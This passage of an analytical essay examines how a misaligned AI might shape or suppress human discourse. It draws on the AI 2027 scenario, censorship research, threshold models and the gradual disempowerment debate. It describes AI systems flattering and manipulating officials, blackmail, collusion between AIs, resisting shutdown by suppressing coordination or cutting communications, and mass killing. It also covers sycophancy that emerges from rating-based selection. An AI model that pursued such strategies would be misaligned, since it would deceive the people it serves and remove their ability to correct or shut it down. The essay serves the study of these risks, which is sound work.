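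In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. Losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend together. Agent-5 slants its advice slightly and trades favours, for instance by telling one official what a senator would want in return for support. It could plausibly attempt a coup by then, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it prefers to work through existing institutions. It considers blackmail only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught.

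A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. Their evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and mass disinformation that did not come true, so Agent-5 has little need to silence its critics. By 2028 AI safety researchers are the butt of jokes, and even suspicious people often grow less wary after long conversations with Agent-5.

Agent-5 then sets the two countries against each other by convincing the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the leading Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing about America. Each side takes people out of military decisions and lets its AI direct the building of factories, which by the end of the year produce a million robots a month. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against people. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty that would replace them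 both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People believe Consensus-1 will serve everyone, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs.

From then on, what people think matters less and less. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery. People who are still unhappy can enjoy the new entertainment or "post angry screeds into the void", and Consensus-1 doesn't bother to stop them. It still asks permission to expand into areas where people live, and gets it easily because it has captured government and the media. In mid-2030, when the remaining people are in its way, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

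At the end of the story, Consensus-1 keeps scans of its victims' brains, and Earth comes to house bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like settings, read reports on what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. The AI creates them because it still wants approval, a drive Agent-4 acquired in training, long after it has stopped caring what people think.

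*AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. It says the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, although Agent-5 is much better than the best. This makes the scenario easier to believe, but it also limits what we can learn from it about persuasion. Agent-5's task is easy because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and because a rival is close behind. The decisive 6–4 vote takes place before Agent-5 exists. With a longer American lead, or a treaty with China, an Agent-5 with only a lobbyist's skill might have failed.

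### Whether societies would push back

Many people in politics want power, and they watch each other closely. Sceptics compare politics to an efficient market. If there were an easy way to gain control of a country, somebody would have tried it and others would have learned to block it. An attacker can exploit a software flaw repeatedly until someone repairs it, but people notice strange behaviour, talk about it and change how they act. An AI that won over one ministry by flattery might find the next one on its guard.

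*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives some support to this view. It forecasts about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, but routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for just 8 of those percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in. The forecast assumes that AI systems do what their controllers intend, so it doesn't directly cover misaligned ones, but a misaligned AI inside a company would face the same government.

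A misaligned AI might gain power by having the government on its side. One of the two largest risks in the forecast is a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that a coup by a small group using AI and a takeover by AI itself follow nearly the same steps, and differ in whom the AI seizes power for. If a misaligned AI worked through a human leader, opponents might think the leader was just ambitious and well advised, and not realize that the AI was taking power for itself.

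People who think a contested society could still lose argue that an AI slightly better than the most successful human politicians could take control of a state, or help someone else to, since Napoleon and Lenin did so with human abilities. A proxy with a dictator's power would be enough for the AI's purposes. Stalin ordered his subjects to build an atomic bomb, and a modern equivalent could order his to build chip factories and robots.

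Napoleon and Lenin may just have been lucky. Many other revolutionaries died in exile, and Lenin himself failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. But an AI could also wait for a war, and it could back many proxies at once and drop those who made no progress. If each of 100 proxies had a 2% chance of success, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

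Using several proxies makes luck less important, but by less than the calculation suggests. The proxies' chances of success would not be independent. Several might want the same office, and a journalist who exposed one could lead investigators to the rest, since all of them would be taking advice from the same system. Each additional proxy is also another person who might reveal the scheme. A proxy who won could turn on the system, because a president with an army can switch off a data centre. To prevent this, the system would have to stay indispensable or know enough of the president's secrets to deter betrayal.

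How fast the technology improves may matter more than how persuasive it eventually becomes. Societies adapt to new forms of influence, but not always in time. Kokotajlo mentions suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. People eventually learned to live with both technologies. Christiano thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which would leave parliaments, newspapers and voters very little time to adapt. The sceptics' argument would be much stronger if progress took decades.

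Rival AIs could help people adapt by exposing each other's manipulation. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only a month behind. A competitor's AI might gain a great deal by showing that OpenBrain's AI was lying. But it might also gain by making a deal with it, as the Chinese AI does in the original scenario, where it alone really understands what Agent-5 is doing. Even if an accusation were honest, an official who watched two brilliant AI advisers accuse each other might trust neither or simply pick a favourite.

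Competition for power also creates demand for the AI's help. A candidate who refuses it has to run against one who accepts it, and companies and armies face the same problem. In an efficient market for power, even people who don't want an AI in control would have a reason to give it a little more access than their rivals did.

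## The case for suppression and surveillance: stopping people from acting together

Even if the freight system sent out every forecast it could produce and set the road hauliers against the rail workers, most legislators might still want to switch it off. If its influence failed in this way, it could try to stop people from acting on what they believe. Those who expect suppression see two reasons for a misaligned AI to do this. People might organise to shut it down, or they might build another AI that could compete with it.

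Organised resistance matters because hardly anyone could stop the freight system alone. A technician who unplugs one machine achieves little if the system has copies in three countries. To shut it down, grid operators, police forces, the company's engineers and several governments would all have to act within a few hours of each other, and they would have to talk to arrange it. If the system kept them from talking, they could all know what it was doing and still be unable to stop it.

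A rival AI could threaten a misaligned one even if most people had given up resisting. MIRI treats this as a reason for a superintelligence to kill people, but a system that couldn't or wouldn't kill them would have the same reason to watch them. At first it might not have to watch many. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, and at constant prices, a billion-dollar system would cost about $1.4 million to reproduce after six years, and thousands of organisations could pay for it. By then, though, the original might have improved so much that a copy of the earlier version would pose no threat.

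Resistance and rivals call for different kinds of suppression. A call to march on a particular day is useless afterwards, so the system would only need to delay it until the day had passed. A published method for training a powerful AI stays useful for as long as anybody has a copy, but only people with many chips can use it, so the system could let everyone else criticize it. It might not have to silence the researchers either. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leading AI project could sabotage its competitors' training runs, or perhaps make their models secretly loyal to itself. A misaligned AI with the same skills could do that too.

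### How one person can stop a crowd

Communication matters to resistance partly because people look at what others are doing before they take a risk. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) assigned each person a threshold, the share of the group that the person must see join before joining too. Thresholds vary because some people have more to gain than others, and some have more to lose from an arrest, which becomes less likely as the crowd grows.

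Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join after seeing one other person riot, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window. That brings in the second, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody joins the first person, and the riot ends with one participant.

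In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. That happens at 100% in the first square and at 1% in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. An observer of a quiet country could make the same mistake and take silence for contentment, even if a single well-placed intervention had produced it.

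This crowd is unusually easy to stop because each step depends on exactly one person. Suppose instead that two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. If an AI keeps any one person at home, the other 99 still riot. Keeping two people at home prevents the riot only if both have a threshold of 0. With any of the other 4,949 possible pairs missing, the remaining 98 people all riot. An AI that chose a pair at random would almost certainly fail. One that had read everybody's messages might know which two to choose, so surveillance can replace a great deal of censorship.

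The AI could also contain this riot without touching anyone, by hiding it. In the model, people decide whether to join based on how many others they see join. If people heard about fewer than half the rioters, the two instigators would count as less than one visible rioter, and nobody would follow them. An unreliable phone network or a news feed that ranked reports from the square too low for anyone to find might be enough.

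Granovetter also applies the model to strikes and votes. In the freight case, a few drivers might be ready to block the depot gates without waiting for anyone else. The system draws up their rotas, so it could send them abroad on three-day deliveries in the week of the strike. The drivers who would have followed them would then never see a blockade start, and the system would not have to delete anything anyone wrote.

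Finding the right people would be harder in practice. Thresholds change from day to day, and many people don't know their own. Granovetter does not try to explain where they come from. An intervention can also change them, since the arrest of a popular organiser may make everyone else angrier. So the model shows that a few interventions could have the same effect as mass censorship if an AI knew enough about people, but not that any AI could know that much.

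### What Chinese censors remove

The closest evidence about how a ruler would choose what to suppress comes from human autocracies, and some of the best measurements come from China. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether censors remove criticism of the state or posts that might bring people together to act, even posts that praise the state. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

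Censors removed roughly 13% of posts overall. The researchers looked at 87 sudden surges in discussion of a topic and compared the share of posts deleted during each surge with the share deleted at other times. On average, the share rose by 27 percentage points when the surge concerned a protest or something likely to cause one. It fell by 1 point when the surge concerned government policy and by 4 points when it concerned other news. People could publish scathing attacks on their leaders. But on a local website the censors deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government also supported, probably because he had a record of organising people. They also deleted a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had set off a rush to buy salt.

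A study of this kind can't rule out that the deleted posts differed in some other way, so the same researchers, King, Pan and Roberts, ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and wrote 1,200 posts by hand. They randomly varied whether each post supported or opposed the government, and whether it was about an event that might lead to collective action. Censors removed posts about such events roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more often than other posts. Whether a post supported the government made no detectable difference. The researchers think Chinese leaders find criticism useful because they can learn from it which local officials are making people angry and need replacing.

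The first study could not detect what people were too frightened to write, and neither study measured the effect of arresting bloggers. The findings are also more than a decade old. Index on Censorship reports that the censors have since begun to police "gloomy emotions" as well as dissent, which is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent crowds.

The Chinese government also adds posts of its own. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts that government employees had written posing as ordinary members of the public. In a random sample of 200, none argued with the government's critics, though journalists and academics had long assumed that such posts did. About 80% of the full set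 was cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts. On the day of riots in Shanshan, in the far west of the country, the district office emailed about them at 5:30 p.m., and by 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects like local economic development.

The researchers estimate that officials across China fabricated about 448 million posts a year. This assumes that officials elsewhere wrote about as many posts per internet user as those in Zhanggong, so the estimate depends heavily on one district. The researchers also could not measure how well the posts distracted people.

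They take the two practices together to mean that the government lets people learn that others share their grievances, but works hard to keep them from learning that others are about to act. That makes sense if people behave as Granovetter's model describes. Reading another complaint about corruption doesn't make someone who is already angry much more likely to riot, but reading that 500 people are in the square may well do so.

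### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, who worked on all three studies, divides censorship into three kinds in the 2014 dissertation *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*. Fear means threatening to punish people for spreading or reading something. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to find, for example by slowing a website down or rearranging search results. Flooding buries information under other material. Roberts explains in an interview, Farrell's *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding work because most internet users are impatient, so a small inconvenience changes what they read. Visible censorship may backfire, because people can infer from it that the government has something to hide.

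In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman similarly argue that dictatorships based on mass repression have largely given way to ones that convince the public the ruler is competent. These rulers still silence people, but they concentrate on the informed minority who know better, and censor them or buy them off.

In the freight case, the informed minority would be the two engineers and perhaps a few hundred others who could understand their logs. If the system found those people well-paid jobs with confidentiality agreements, it could let everyone else debate its future freely, because they would be relying on the system's forecasts. On this evidence, we should expect a misaligned AI to shape what most people believe and suppress only a few people.

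### Cutting communications once, or watching all the time

Friction and flooding have to continue for as long as the threat does, but an AI could cut communications just once, at a decisive moment. Suppose the freight system needs another 36 hours to move its copies to data centres that no government controls, and parliament votes tomorrow. If it took down the phone network tonight, the grid operators, police and legislators could not coordinate, and the system would not have to work out which of them mattered most.

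However, everyone would notice a blackout. People who had doubted the engineers might start to believe them, and the system would lose contact with its own lorries and depots. A blackout therefore makes sense only if a short delay is enough for the system to win and secrecy is no longer useful. If the system had to restore the network before it was safe itself, the public would have much better evidence against it.

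Sudden censorship also leads people to learn ways around it so they can regain information they are used to having (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018, *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*). When China blocked Instagram, for example, many users got past the national firewall for the first time. But these users could still find the tools they needed online. In a complete blackout, people would have to fall back on radios, leaflets and knocking on doors. Those methods are slow, although a system that watches people through their phones would have more trouble monitoring them.

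Gradual censorship gives people less reason to learn how to evade it, since they are less likely to miss what they never had. Constant monitoring can also catch threats that nobody foresaw, such as a laboratory that starts training a rival AI ten years after everyone else has given up. An AI might well read messages for years and also cut the network for one night.

### Where an AI differs from an autocrat

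A misaligned AI that was still pretending to be obedient would have even more reason than the Chinese government to hinder communication in ways that look like technical faults. People in an autocracy generally know that the state employs censors, but a single deleted post could expose the AI.

The explanation for why China tolerates criticism may not apply to AI either. A government that rules through hundreds of thousands of local officials needs to know which of them are doing badly. An AI that ran its factories with robots would have no officials to check on, and if it could read private messages, it would learn little from public ones. It would then have no use for complaints, but it would also have little to fear from them.

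Chinese censors may also have been selective because there were too few of them to censor more. Individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each in 2011, and the state had another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police. They did most of the work by hand because software could not interpret posts. A keyword search could find posts that mentioned Zengcheng, where there had been protests, but somebody had to separate those about the protests from those about the town's lychee harvest. In the 2014 experiment, automatic filters on 66 of the 100 sites held back 40% of all the posts the researchers submitted. These filters were, if anything, slightly more likely to hold back posts that favoured the government, and human censors had to correct the mistakes.

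Language models can now distinguish a protest from a harvest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, and links such technologies to self-censorship. Xi Jinping appears to see AI more as a help to online control than as a threat to it, according to CSET's introduction to *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a summary of his November 2025 speech.

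AI would save the most labor in monitoring private conversation. If 50 million adults in a country each spent two hours a day talking to one other person, they would produce 50 million hours of conversation daily. To hear all of it, a state would need more than six million people listening in eight-hour shifts, and those listeners would also hear everything the state didn't want known. An AI with enough computing power could monitor every conversation without them, and would not have to guess in advance whose were worth hearing.

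### Surveillance without human enforcers

Knowing which driver will block the gate helps little unless someone can stop the driver. According to Davidson and colleagues, rulers have always been limited by their need for people to carry out their orders. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order they think is wrong. Soldiers have thresholds too, so a soldier is more likely to lower his rifle after seeing others do it.

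Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. If robots replaced soldiers and AI systems replaced officials, a small group or a single person could command all of them. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail too, because the ruler could replace the strikers. The whole AI workforce might be copies of one system, in which case a crowd could not hope to win over some of them and wait for the rest to follow.

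Their report is mainly about human coup leaders whose AI systems obey them. They also consider leaders who try to seize power with AI systems that are secretly misaligned, and expect that such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. By then the leader would have built the cameras, the databases and the robot police, and dismissed the people who might have refused to use them against the public. A misaligned AI could acquire a surveillance state this way without arguing for one. Until robots can do police work, it would have to rely on human officers, who might question orders to arrest lorry drivers.

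AI could also make such a state last much longer. Human regimes often end when a ruler dies, successors quarrel or the army changes sides. An AI doesn't grow old, and it can pass on its goals by copying them exactly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cited by Davidson and colleagues, argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely, which they call lock-in. A LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration*, warns of states more stable and more totalitarian than any before them. If the ruler controlled only one country, however, other countries could still intervene.

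An AI that wanted to stay in power for a very long time would have to take small risks seriously. If people had a 1% chance each year of overthrowing it or building a successful rival, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99¹⁰⁰). If permanent surveillance cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, its chance of survival would rise to 99%. An AI with very long-term goals might devote substantial resources to such surveillance, as long as people could still threaten it at all.

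### Would an AI watch people it did not need?

Human rulers watch their subjects partly because they need them. An AI with robots for workers and police might find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them forever. On this view, a permanent surveillance state run by a misaligned AI makes little sense, because any AI able to maintain one could also kill its subjects.

This is a serious objection to the idea of permanent surveillance. Answering it requires a reason for the AI to keep people alive. Its goals might give human lives some small value, or another AI might threaten to retaliate if it killed anyone. The objection is weaker when applied to the coup leaders whom Davidson and colleagues discuss. They are humans with obedient AI systems, and most human rulers want people to rule.

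It says much less about the period when the AI still needs people. During that period the AI, like Sable, has to keep people alive but also has a reason to stop them from organising. The freight system would be in this position for as long as it needed human drivers and repair crews.

Even an AI that had decided to kill everyone might have to suppress communication first. A person's threshold depends on how dangerous joining in is compared with staying at home, and people who expect to die at home have little to lose by joining. If news of the plan got out, thresholds would fall sharply among the public, the police and the engineers at the power stations at the same time. Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, can let people post whatever they like until the end because most of them trust it. An AI without that trust would have to keep people from warning each other until the killing was under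 way. A blackout of a few hours might be enough, and most people would die before they found a way around it.

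## The case that discourse could slip from human control without any system aiming at it

In every case so far, an AI system has had a goal of its own, and human discourse has helped it, hindered it or made no difference. Some writers think people could lose control of public debate without any such goal. Suppose the freight system does exactly what its makers intended, and so do thousands of other AI systems. One writes a newspaper's headlines, and the owners score it on subscription renewals. Another summarises letters to legislators and scores well when the legislators' staff say they feel informed. Lorry drivers ask a third whether a strike would be worthwhile, and its operator trains it to give answers people rate highly. None of these systems is trying to influence politics, but after ten years they might have changed what the newspaper covers, which letters legislators hear about and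 how willing drivers are to strike.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, with no planned takeover. These systems serve people as well as they do now partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason, the paper argues, is that the systems depend on people. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas depend on people to believe them and pass them on. If AI could do all of this, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want, and people would have less to bargain with.

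### How culture could stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media, which includes most of human discourse. They treat it as a kind of evolution in which some ideas get repeated more often than others. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. But even harmful ideas have needed living people to repeat them, which has limited how destructive an idea could be and still survive. For example, a sect that taught its members to stop eating would soon have no one left to spread the teaching.

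AI could remove the limit. If AI systems wrote most texts, chose which ones to recommend and summarised them for other AI systems, an idea could spread without benefiting its human followers, and perhaps without having any.

People would have ordinary reasons to let this happen. Most of us can't get unlimited patience and affection from other people, and a chatbot can supply something like both. AI can also produce songs, stories and news analysis cheaply and fit them to each reader. Once enough of a person's friends and colleagues rely on AI, refusing to use it puts that person at a disadvantage, much like going to court without a lawyer.

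As AI did more of the writing and choosing, ideas that AI systems could easily process and reproduce would gain an advantage. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, which did little harm, because it seems to have lasted partly by being easy for machines to reproduce.

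They also expect culture to change faster. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. AI could test new conspiracy theories or political slogans far faster than that, and people might still be learning to recognise one when the next arrived.

People could lose control of culture while enjoying it more than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. In a worse outcome, AI systems would fight cultural battles that people could barely follow, using people as a resource.

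Influence in the economy, culture or the state carries over to the other two, whatever its purpose. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits to change both laws and attitudes. Similarly, a company that gains by replacing workers with AI can pay for lobbying and publicity in favour of replacing more of them. This could weaken the checks between the three systems, such as voters' ability to elect a government that would regulate AI companies if they distorted public debate.

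Solving a problem in one system can also create one in another. A government that protected the public from harmful AI content would have to decide what counts as harmful, which would give it great power over what citizens hear. If it also got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to use that power for the citizens' benefit. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil already depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to have less say.

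All of this could happen because companies want profits, states want to keep up with their rivals, and individuals want good advice and company.

### When systems optimise what people can measure

The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a related process. Trial and error works well for goals we can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure the result. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to be much better at persuading Bob than at informing him.

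A simple model shows how this could happen without anyone wanting to mislead Bob. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers by

S = U + F,

where U is how useful an answer is and F is how flattering it is. Say that U and F vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the company keeps whichever answer gets the highest rating. If it chooses between two answers, the winner will on average be 0.4 standard deviations more flattering than a typical answer. If it chooses among a thousand, the winner will be 2.3 standard deviations more flattering. It will also be 2.3 standard deviations more useful, so users will have good reason to be pleased with it. But an answer can't be more correct than completely correct. Once usefulness nears its ceiling, further selection will mostly add flattery.

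Christiano applies the same reasoning to whole institutions. Police forces that used AI to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer might at first prevent more crime. Eventually they would get better scores by hiding their failures, discouraging complaints and manipulating citizens. A target that sounded sensible when it was set would thus lead police to suppress discourse. Legislation could likewise end up producing convincing stories about problems instead of solving them.

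Christiano thinks people can still steer society by discussing what kind of future they would like. He expects such discussion to have less influence as it competes with reasoning that machines have refined by trial and error. People would notice and fix some failures, until the fixes became too complicated to design without AI. They might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer.

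Christiano describes a world in which developers have failed to make AI systems that try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that people could lose influence even if every system followed its instructions. This claim is harder to establish, and most of their critics focus on it.

### Early cases

In a few cases since 2025, AI systems have changed what people said in public, apparently without planning to. The best-documented case involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model's answers too flattering. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5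 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, about 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work, and some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't infer from them how most users felt, and people may exaggerate grief in public. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users also argued that the replacement was inadequate and that OpenAI's decisions about the model were unreasonable.

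*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model had no interest in its own survival. Some people loved OpenAI's GPT-4o and campaigned to keep it, as people do with discontinued cars and cancelled television series. Neither Lai nor Wu tested whether GPT-4o had encouraged the campaign, but ordinary attachment and inconvenience are enough to explain it. The campaign had limited success, since GPT-4o lasted only another 190 days in ChatGPT. Still, it shows that an AI system can gain political supporters without recruiting them. The patients and shippers who benefit from the freight system might defend it in the same way.

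The second case looks more like the work of an agent. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes chatbot characters, mostly on GPT-4o, that led users to spread their texts. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they constantly wrote about spirals, along with consciousness and "recursion". Typically, a user would announce on Reddit that their AI had awakened, then post its manifestos in one forum after another. Many users also shared "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5.

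Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o. The activity fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI removed the model. But Lopez read accounts by hand and did not count cases systematically, so these dates are rough, and we don't know how many people were involved.

Lopez thinks the characters more likely emerged without a plan, but considers deliberate action possible. Some of the manifestos had the stated purpose of getting their ideas into the training data of future models, which suggests planning. But chatbots produce enormous numbers of texts, and the few that make readers want to copy them will become common. A text that includes a request to share it is more likely to spread, as a chain letter is, whether or not its author wants anything.

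One commenter objected that this explanation leaves out what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is asking for help would naturally post its messages. The commenter said Lopez's approach was like explaining Christianity as an unusual text that infects its readers, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Another commenter replied that texts claiming sentience would spread whether or not the claim was correct. Both can be right, since people's beliefs make some texts spread faster than others. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks the more useful question of what the comparison with parasites predicts.

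The most widespread change so far may also be the most trivial, a shift in vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, 2024) examined about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and conversational podcasts. It found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had helped to write, though this is less likely in podcasts. The study suggests that an AI system's habits can pass into the speech of people who never chose to adopt them, even if the system does not aim to change how people speak. It measured only vocabulary, so it does not show that chatbots change what people think.

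### Whether people would notice and resist

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose control of culture if they kept their wealth. AI might produce nearly everything they read and watch, but they would still choose what to pay for. He argues that people harmed by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing, so demand would shift towards content that was good for people.

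Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that this treats people's preferences as fixed, although culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore influence what people want to buy. His example was American right-wing discourse on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan have influenced even Elon Musk, who has more than ten million times their wealth. Davidson answered that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that humans would own the AI systems that made the content. Another commenter pointed out that humans already own plenty of companies that produce clickbait. Human ownership doesn't help much if the owners' profits depend on clicks.

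A commenter made a better argument for Davidson's side by discussing the court of Louis XVI. Its members read Voltaire, although his ideas threatened them, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured human control funded only 1% of AI-written content, they might produce work about as engaging as everyone else's, and readers could choose it if they agreed with it. This would work only if readers saw that work alongside the rest. If an AI system selected their news to maximise the time they spent reading, the 1% might reach very few of them.

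Davidson also thinks AI systems that served their users well would help those users resist. A president or chief executive with a truthful and very capable assistant would learn that current policies were leading to disaster, and the few people in charge of leading states and companies could agree to change course. He thinks it is about ten times as likely that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe or a few people seize extreme power as that everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI.

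Kulveit replied that an AI could be "aligned" in the sense that it does what its developer wants, and handles conflicts between instructions reasonably well, without protecting humanity's influence in general. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution and leave human leaders to approve whatever it proposed. Leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers when better ones are available.

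Davidson described another way his argument could fail. People might prefer AI that praised their own political side, and companies might stop offering truthful AI on subjects that embarrassed them. A minority would still hear the warnings, but everyone else would take them as insults. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it fairly unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might extend to questions they can't check.

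Others think that people would fight back long before they lost control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include feedback that speeds up the loss but none that slows it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to divide society into people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced, perhaps leading to serious conflict before it is advanced enough to take over.

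Resistance would make a quiet decline less likely, as a dispute in the comments on Davidson's post suggests. Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal power can become empty, since officials now collect taxes in the King's name without asking what he wants. A commenter replied that British kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

But resistance may fail. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and they lived at a time when the economy still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective as states come to rely on AI for police work and revenue. People may also organise on behalf of AI. The #keep4o campaigners, for example, protested against a technology company to demand continued access to its product.

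A takeover could also come first. One commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, expects faster progress and more concentrated power than his argument assumes. Another thinks the word "gradual" misleads readers, because the process might take anywhere from a few months to several years. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, though he thinks something well might. Christiano also concedes that very fast progress might leave companies and governments no time to adopt AI widely, which his account requires.

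Davidson would work on takeover before gradual disempowerment because takeover would happen faster and may leave no second chance. People will be able to watch gradual disempowerment as it happens and respond with better information. This ordering is sensible if people can still recognise the problem when it arrives, but Christiano worries that gradual disempowerment would weaken their ability to do so.

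Even if a takeover came within a few years, the early stages of this process could make it easier. A misaligned AI that wanted to influence legislators would have much less work to do if another system already summarised their letters. It could start its campaign among people who relied on AI for news, advice and companionship, some of whom had already organised to stop a company from switching off an AI system.

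## How long the system would need people, and when interference would pay

The freight system has a reason to care what lorry drivers say for as long as it needs them. Much of the disagreement over whether a misaligned AI would ignore human discourse is about whether it would need people for months or for decades.

### What AI still needed people for in late 2026

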